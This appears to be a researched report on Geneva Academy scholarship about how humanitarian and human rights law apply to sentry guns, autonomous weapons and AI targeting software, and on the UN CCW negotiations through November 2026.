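If a sentry gun shoots a neighbouring state's border guards in peacetime, it could start an international armed conflict. Humanitarian law would then apply, and soldiers on both sides would become lawful targets. Most scholars think that even minor fighting between states is enough to start such a conflict. Brehm follows Djemila Carron, whose Geneva doctoral thesis adds two conditions: the force must cause physical harm or serious disruption, and it must be directly linked to a state's intent to fight another state. The ICRC shares this view on intent, under which a mistake or an act outside a soldier's authority does not start an armed conflict.

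Carron had already argued that laying a mine does no immediate harm, and that by the time it explodes, the link to the state's intent may be too remote for an armed conflict to exist. Brehm applies the same reasoning to a gun installed for border control. If it shoots a neighbouring state's guards when nobody decided to attack them, there is no armed conflict, and human rights law still governs the shooting. She accepts that the neighbouring government may reasonably assume the attack was deliberate. The shooting could therefore easily provoke a war, even though it would not legally be an act of war itself.

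Control through sensors is close enough to create human rights duties but too remote to show an intent to fight. These claims are compatible because having power over people is different from having a particular purpose when acting. For example, a prison governor can have power over every inmate without having intended a guard's assault on one of them.

But remoteness is a poor reason for denying intent. A government could set a gun to kill foreign soldiers and leave it alone for a year, and its intent would be as clear as if it had sent a platoon. Brehm avoids that result by limiting her conclusion to weapons not deployed for hostilities, so her conclusion depends on the purpose of the deployment. That purpose can change while the gun stays the same. If ministers learn that the gun has killed foreign guards and leave it switched on, they will struggle to describe further deaths as mistakes.

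Her answer also disadvantages the neighbour's soldiers, because without an armed conflict they cannot claim prisoner-of-war status if captured. She prefers to resolve doubt in favour of peace, which is sensible when the alternative is a general licence to shoot soldiers.

### When firing is part of the fighting

Even during a war, some uses of force count as policing. For force to count as part of the war, Brehm requires a "belligerent nexus", meaning that people must intend the force to help one side by harming the other. A gun that protects a power plant from thieves does not meet this test just because the country is at war. To use it as a weapon of war, members of the armed forces must control it fairly closely for that purpose.

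But if troops hold an area so firmly that they could arrest someone, there is less military need to kill that person, and she thinks the law enforcement rules should apply again. ICRC guidance from 2009 also takes such control into account. Many experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting disagreed, saying that what mattered was whether the person was a lawful target, such as an enemy soldier. In their view, a sentry gun far behind the lines could lawfully fire at any enemy soldier who came within range.

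The targeting rules apply to each "attack", so it also matters where one attack ends and the next begins. A gun might stay on for 90 days and fire twelve times. The drafters of Additional Protocol I reportedly thought that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. If the same is true of the gun, each person it selects is the object of a separate attack, and someone must apply the rules at least twelve times, which would leave little or no room for autonomous operation. If the attack instead begins when a soldier switches the gun on, one judgement covers all twelve shootings, though nobody knew on the first day how many there would be or who would be nearby. Brehm does not fully commit to the narrower reading, but she insists that people limit each attack in space and time and suggests that the law may need explicit restrictions.

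### Deciding on force person by person

The second half of the briefing covers how human rights law applies when a sentry gun is used. The closest precedent is the border of communist East Germany, where mines and tripwire-triggered fragmentation devices killed people fleeing to the West. The former head of the border troops argued that the mines lay in military zones behind high fences and warning signs, and that everyone knew the danger. Advocates of sentry guns make a similar argument about the Korean zone. The European Court of Human Rights rejected such arguments in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz* (2001), objecting to the devices' "automatic and indiscriminate effect" and to categorical orders to stop fugitives at any cost. The judges considered the whole border regime, which existed to keep almost an entire population from leaving, so the case does not show that every automatic device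 is unlawful.

A Turkish case involved something closer to an ordinary perimeter. Erkan Erol, a boy following his sheep, lost a leg in a minefield that security forces had laid around their station. They had fenced the area, put up signs and warned the village. The Court accepted that the mines were meant to protect the station, but in 2006 it found the precautions clearly insufficient, especially on grazing land. Brehm infers that human rights law does not completely rule out automated killing zones, but that the state must keep out anyone the weapon might hit whom the state may not lawfully kill. Even the Korean zone does not fully meet that standard, since defectors and, once, a South Korean civilian have crossed it.

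Better recognition software would not solve this, because the right to life also protects smugglers and armed intruders. In cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, the Court held that officials must ask whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when someone is suspected of carrying a weapon, wears an enemy uniform or ignores a warning. Replacing guards with a machine also removes a common reason for shooting, which is to defend a guard's life. This argument works well when no one is behind the fence, but it is weaker when an intruder threatens people inside. In that situation, there is a stronger case for a quick human decision than for leaving humans out of the decision.

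Brehm leaves open one exception, which Heyns had suggested. A police marksman may be too slow to hit a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, so officers could choose the target and let a machine time the shot. They would supervise the machine constantly and use it only at that scene.

She argues that these demands also apply to "non-lethal" weapons. Tear-gas grenades have killed people, and a robot that merely blocks someone's way restricts their freedom of movement. If it holds them, even briefly, it may deprive them of liberty, which brings further duties. In a case from Azerbaijan, a database error led officials to hold a passenger at an airport, and the Court found no unlawful detention because an official had corrected the mistake in time. If a patrol robot with pepper spray and no one to consult had held the passenger, there would have been no official to correct the mistake.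 Humanitarian law does allow armies to intern captured enemy soldiers as a category, so a machine might in theory detain them, but the procedural safeguards would rarely permit this in practice.

### Killing by category in war

Since enemy soldiers are lawful targets as a category, autonomous weapons have some lawful uses in war. Brehm accepts that a machine could treat anything with a tank's shape and heat as a target if the machine's range and operating time are short enough. A human shape is a much less reliable sign of a lawful target, because the person may be surrendering or wounded. Brehm returned to this problem in *Targeting people* (2019).

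Schmitt and his co-author Jeffrey Thurnher thought that programmers could set thresholds for doubt and for acceptable civilian harm. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti replied that nobody can fix in advance what will be reasonable in a particular attack, so people must be able to change the decision until the end. Peter Margulies took a middle position he called "dynamic diligence", which combined limits on where and how long the machine operates with frequent checks on what it is doing. Brehm's position is close to Margulies's. She accepts cruise missiles, which may be unsteered after launch, if the attack is sufficiently limited. This suggests that her main objection is to long independent operation. She does not specify how often a commander must check, and an hour between checks might be reasonable in a desert but reckless beside a road.

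### Sorting people by algorithm

An autonomous weapon designed to detect suspicious patterns of life needs data about everyone it might flag. Brehm connects this to cases on mass surveillance and profiling. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched databases for hidden terrorists using criteria such as age, sex, religion and country of birth. The search affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people. Germany's constitutional court held in 2006 that a general fear of terrorism could not justify it, and that police needed facts pointing to a concrete threat. That fear would be an even weaker justification for shooting someone.

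Brehm also objects to the error rate, because anyone who sets a recognition threshold accepts in advance that the weapon will select some people wrongly. She argues that even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, that would not settle whether the state treated each person with respect. She compares automatic killing with mandatory death sentences, which several courts have rejected because they ignore individual circumstances. The comparison is persuasive for policing but less so for combat, where soldiers may lawfully kill enemies without considering what any of them deserves.

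Her procedural argument goes further. When state agents kill someone, even during armed conflict, the authorities must investigate in a way that can establish whether the force was justified. Brehm concludes that using a weapon whose decisions nobody can explain would itself violate the right to life. This may be too strong, because a video could show that the dead man was aiming a rifle at a nurse, even if nobody could explain the software. But investigators would not know whether the weapon had reacted to the rifle or to his beard, so they could not tell whether it would shoot other bearded men. She also argues, by analogy with secret surveillance, that people living within the weapon's range should be able to challenge its deployment before it shoots anyone.

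### How much human control

Brehm's requirements depend on whether the force is part of hostilities. Outside hostilities, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" each time the weapon uses force. During hostilities, they must actively control each attack, continuously or at frequent intervals, and limit it in space and time so that they can notice changes and respond. In both settings, they must know in time which body of law applies and be able to explain why the system selected a target.

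This comes close to a ban in policing, because a machine is no longer attacking without further human intervention if an officer takes part personally in every use of force. In war, it permits some autonomy within an attack, so the length of an "attack" matters a lot.

Consider a constructed example: an automatic gun that plays a recorded warning and then fires at any human shape that keeps coming.

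A man who crosses a peacetime border at two in the morning with something long on his shoulder and ignores a warning might be a smuggler or a deaf farmer carrying a spade. If nobody is near him, he threatens no one's life, so the armed border system is not allowed to fire. The state can lawfully use the system's camera to alert a patrol, but an officer must make any decision to shoot.

At a wartime front line, soldiers switch on the same gun for one night to cover a field that all civilians have left. They are allowed to kill enemy infantry who advance across it. A sergeant still has to watch the screen and be able to stop the gun, because a medic or a man with his hands up has the same outline as an attacker. If the unit leaves the gun on for three months and farmers come back, the soldiers can no longer rely on the judgement they made on the first night.

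Five kilometres behind that line, the army guards a prisoner-of-war camp with an identical gun. The prisoners are enemy soldiers, but their captors control them. The Third Geneva Convention treats shooting at escaping prisoners as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. Under the ICRC's commentary, guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses a marked "death line". These rules are much closer to those for the peacetime border than to those for the front.

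The gun recognises human shapes equally well in all three places. If the army advances, the front-line gun may end up guarding a road full of returning civilians, with no software to detect that the applicable law has changed.

### The side event in Geneva

Brehm wanted states to write the duty of human control into law. She feared that governments would otherwise formally keep the old rules but interpret them loosely enough to allow the new weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Geneva Academy news item from May 2017, she said the new Group of Governmental Experts was well placed to draft such a requirement.

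The Academy and the Swiss foreign ministry took the study to that group on 13 November 2017, the opening day of its first meeting. The Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the announcement of the lunchtime side event, lists Brehm and Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School as speakers and Nikolas Stürchler of the foreign ministry as moderator. Lewis was there because of *War-Algorithm Accountability* (Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh, 2016), which examined any computer code that a built system can put into effect in relation to armed conflict, whether or not the system is a weapon. The organisers planned to tell delegates that humanitarian law and human rights law already constrain both the use and the development of autonomous weapons, and invited them to discuss how to ensure compliance.

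Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports that the experts concluded that week that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems and that states remain responsible for deploying them. Brehm did not dispute either point, but the forum was a poor fit for her proposal because the CCW does not cover weapons that states use for law enforcement, even during a war. A rule on human control adopted there could apply to guns at the front line but not to those at borders and prison camps.

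## Research on military AI and the UN talks, 2018 to 2026

Both briefings dealt with machines that attack without human approval. After 2017, the Academy's researchers turned increasingly to software that helps people decide what or whom to attack but leaves the firing to them. The rules under discussion at the CCW would not cover most of this software, because it does not fire anything.

### From weapons to the digital battlefield

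Robin Geiß, who then held the Academy's Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law, led the change. In early 2020 he gave a lecture on "disruptive military technologies", which the Academy advertised as a look at where they might fall outside international law altogether. That October he began a project with the ICRC on cyber operations, artificial intelligence, robotics and space technology, according to the Academy's *New Research Initiative Addresses the Digitalization of Armed Conflict* (2020).

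The ICRC lists the questions behind the project: what risks digital warfare creates for people affected by it, whether international law addresses those risks, and what new law or policy might help if it does not. The project started from harm to people, whereas the earlier briefings had started from a type of weapon and worked out which rules applied. It could therefore cover both a cyberattack on hospital records and a targeting program that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter.

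Henning Lahmann's primer on the future digital battlefield surveyed this field. The Geneva Academy's *Assessing the Impact of Novel Technologies for Humanitarian Protection in Armed Conflict* describes it as an overview that hints at legal solutions but does not attempt definitive answers. Marco Roscini, who succeeded Geiß in the Swiss Chair, valued it mainly as a basis for later research. It is closer to a research agenda than to the sustained arguments of Sassòli or Brehm.

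### Software that recommends targets

The most substantial result so far is a report on AI-based decision support systems, published in May 2024. These systems combine material such as satellite images, drone video and intercepted calls to produce analyses, predictions or recommendations for officers. Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Academy drafted the report, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC. According to the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024), the report draws on two expert workshops and aims at a preliminary understanding of the risks. Workshops can help identify how an officer might come to defer to a computer, but they cannot measure how often this happens.

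In August 2024 Greipl returned to the subject with Zhou, an ICRC lawyer. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), they considered both the dangers of these systems and their potential to help preserve human judgement in legal decisions on the use of force. They proposed constraints on the design of the software and on how armies use it. Both are necessary. For example, a designer could make the software show how old the evidence behind a recommendation is, but only a commander can decide how many recommendations an officer must handle in a day.

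These systems are sold mainly on their speed, which can easily reduce the time for checking targets. Suppose a team of analysts finds ten possible targets a day and one officer reviews them over eight hours, which allows 48 minutes for each. If software finds a hundred and the army does not add reviewers, the officer has less than five minutes for each. The law sets no minimum review time, but it requires feasible precautions, and an army that used to spend 48 minutes on a target will find it hard to argue that only five were feasible. Commanders could instead use the time the software saves on searching to check each target for longer, though wartime pressure usually discourages this.

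Errors in the data are a separate problem, and a high accuracy figure can hide them. In a constructed example, software scans records on a million adults, 5,000 of whom are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The resulting list contains 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, so more than two-thirds of it is civilians. Even if reviewing officers remove half of the civilians and none of the fighters, civilians still outnumber fighters on the list. The errors may also fall mostly on one group, such as men who share phones or change address often, because the software has learned from earlier cases in which fighters did the same.

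Officers would have to be unusually sceptical to correct a list like this one. People tend to give too much weight to a computer's answer, especially when they are tired or hurried, which psychologists call automation bias. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using Lavender, a program that marked suspected militants in Gaza, often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to verify targets independently. If the magazine's account is right, the officers exercised hardly any judgement, even though they made every decision.

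Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed military uses of such software for the University of Southern Denmark and paid more attention to how people and machines interact. *Deciding with AI Systems*, a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, is harsher. It argues that humanitarian law, which exists to protect people, increasingly serves to justify destruction, and warns that software marketed as accurate could make this easier. The risk exists even if the software works well, because a commander who can point to a precise-looking estimate of civilian deaths may feel less need to explain why that number was acceptable. Sassòli's proposed formula for proportionality had the same weakness.

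In 2025 the ICRC and the Academy published a report on civilians who take part in cyber operations and other digital activities during armed conflict. According to Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*, it covers when civilians and technology companies may lose their protection from attack and what obligations civilians have. These questions also matter for targeting software, because civilians may supply much of its data. A shopkeeper who photographs a passing tank and sends its position to the army through a phone app may be taking a direct part in hostilities and, if so, could lawfully be shot while doing it.

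The Academy's project with the ICRC seems to be over. *Digitalization of armed conflicts*, on the Academy's new website, describes the project in the past tense, and most pages about the older research have moved to an archive site. The Academy still teaches and publishes.

### The draft text at the CCW

During these years the Group of Governmental Experts worked on autonomous weapons rather than military AI more broadly. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair circulated a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 parties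 to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the 128 parties, but a majority has little effect in a forum that needs consensus.

The group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August. The second session was due to end on 4 September, but delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a good enough foundation for negotiating a treaty.

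#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. This is broader than the definition in the 2014 briefing, which excluded any weapon with a working override. The new wording probably covers a ship's gun like Phalanx, which can fire by itself while a sailor watches and could kill an aircraft's crew. The Super aEgis II is harder to classify because an operator has to unlock it, but the underlying machine may still be capable of firing without one.

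In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the word "capable" may cover more than states intended. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated". That wording would have excluded a military weather station, because a missile battery can use its data but can also fire without them. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and guns, the parts that help to attack a target may differ from one target to the next.

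This affects the software that Greipl studied. A program that identifies vehicles in drone video for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon. If the army connects the same program to a gun that fires by itself, the program becomes part of one. An army can keep a system outside the definition by having someone approve each attack, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. The General Assembly has opened a separate discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons, but it is at a much earlier stage.

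The adopted definition is based on loss of life, so it excludes any machine that cannot kill. In this respect it is narrower than Brehm's approach, since she wanted the same scrutiny for machines that use pepper spray or hold people in place.

#### Limits of time and area

Both briefings concluded that a commander's judgement before launch is valid only for a limited time and place. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), contains this idea. Under the draft, states should control a weapon's effects by limiting its types of target, where and how long it operates, and how many times it can engage a target by itself.

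Brehm did not fully settle whether a gun that stays on for 90 days and fires twelve times carries out one attack or twelve. The last of these limits, a cap on engagements, could make the answer less important, because someone would have to look again when the gun reached the cap. But the draft sets no maximum for the cap. An army could set it at one, which would come close to what Brehm wanted, or at a hundred, which would hardly restrict the gun.

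The December draft also provides that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. An anti-tank drone that nobody can recall would meet this condition if it destroyed itself after ten minutes, though the rules on precautions, which the draft restates, would still forbid releasing it over a town. The time limit only keeps the drone from operating after the commander's judgement is out of date, and doesn't correct a judgement that was wrong when the drone was released.

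States removed one of the more useful limits in 2026. The December draft had restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft no longer limited them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to civilian use. A tank's status does not change in this way, so a machine that attacks only tanks is less likely to act on an outdated judgement. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas had reached a similar view when they limited lawful use mostly to static, uncluttered places.

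#### Human rights and policing

The December draft leaves out almost all of Brehm's main subject. It refers many times to humanitarian law and sometimes to international law in general, but never to human rights law or policing. It does require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations. Brehm wanted investigations that could establish whether a killing was justified, and an army investigating itself in private may not do that.

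The scope of the CCW explains most of this silence, and states that wanted a text by September had little reason to reopen the question. The ICRC raised it anyway in its August 2026 paper, warning that police and other security forces might acquire autonomous weapons designed to target people. It said that using them would probably be incompatible with the rule that force must be absolutely necessary and a last resort. The ICRC proposed a complete ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. A ban in a CCW protocol would not directly govern a border police force in peacetime, but it could still help, because manufacturers would have fewer customers for such weapons if no army could buy them.

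The General Assembly has no such restriction on its mandate, and it held its own informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. It would be a more natural place for Brehm's proposals, though its resolutions do not bind states.

#### Legal reviews

The December draft treats weapons reviews much as the 2014 briefing did. States should review an autonomous weapon during study, development, acquisition or adoption, review later changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets, and test it in realistic simulations. Another provision addresses the worry about weapons that keep learning after their review. Under it, the system should not be able to change the limits of its mission significantly without a person intervening.

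The word "should" weakens all of this. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must carry out reviews anyway, but for those that have not, including the United States, the draft would only recommend them. The draft says states should take the measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked states to delete those words because the campaign wanted the measures to become duties. The draft also encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Governments would therefore still judge their own weapons, usually in secret, which was also the weakness of the burden of proof in the 2014 briefing.

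Testing remained contentious until the end of the talks. On 2 September Mexico's delegate argued that weapons must be tested in conditions as unpredictable as real combat because their algorithms may be biased, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026). This aim is sensible, but no test can include everything an enemy might try. If Sari is right about the definition, reviewers may also have to examine sensors and analytical software that nobody has previously treated as weapons. Some of the systems in Greipl's report could then need a legal review whenever an army links them to an autonomous gun.

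### The November 2026 conference

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which the parties to the CCW held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed Russia for the delay.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and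 2028 to elaborate an international instrument. They will decide whether it is binding once they have drafted it.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. Both views have some merit. The group previously had to collect elements for an instrument, and now it has to write one. But the United States and Russia have not accepted that the result will bind them, and either can still block it in 2028.

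### What the Academy influenced

Several provisions in the drafts resemble arguments that Academy researchers made years earlier. The December text affirms that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines, which was Sassòli's position in 2014. It also prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and Sassòli had defended autonomous weapons only if they met much the same requirement. The July 2026 draft requires explainability, and Brehm had insisted that people be able to explain why a system selected a target.

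None of this proves that delegates took the ideas from Geneva scholars. Most states that spoke in 2014 already wanted meaningful human control, a phrase the campaign group Article 36 had begun circulating the year before. Heyns had raised the human rights questions in 2013, and Human Rights Watch published a report on them in 2014, three years before Brehm. In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC made an argument about policing very similar to Brehm's, but it cited the UN human rights office for the point and did not mention the Academy.

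Brehm took her expertise from the Academy to the campaign group Article 36, and her later work shows how hard it is to separate one institution's influence from another's. *Targeting people* (2019), which she wrote for Article 36, examined whether states should regulate weapons that target people more strictly than weapons that target objects. The group was then developing the idea of a "target profile", the pattern of sensor data that causes a weapon to apply force. Its paper *Target profiles* (2020) proposed the idea as a building block for defining and regulating autonomous weapons. The ICRC used the same term in August 2026 when it proposed a ban on weapons whose target profile represents a person. The shared term is a visible link between the group's paper and proposed treaty language, and neither briefing has an equally clear one.

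The Academy's documented influence is mostly on other specialists. It brought them together at Divonne in 2013. Sassòli spoke to states in 2014, and Brehm presented her study to delegates in 2017. Geiß left in 2021 to direct UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Nadibaidze and colleagues thanked Greipl for comments on drafts of their report. These connections gave the researchers an audience but do not show that any government changed its position.

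The ICRC, UNIDIR and the campaigns had much more opportunity than the Academy to affect the text. The ICRC has a recognised role in developing humanitarian law, and delegates discuss its suggested wording line by line. In 2021 it recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and the drafts contain a close counterpart to the first ban. UNIDIR works for the states that negotiate. The campaigns keep count of their supporters and press governments to join them. The Academy has no collective position to promote, and its researchers disagreed. A delegate could have cited Sassòli in favour of autonomous weapons and Brehm in favour of strict limits on them.

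The Academy's work on decision support systems may have had more effect, because the ICRC took part from the start. Greipl wrote the main report with ICRC staff and co-wrote the first post in the ICRC's blog series on the subject with one of its lawyers. Because the two institutions wrote together, outsiders cannot tell which one persuaded the other. The ICRC can also draw on work that an Academy researcher drafted when it advises governments on these systems.
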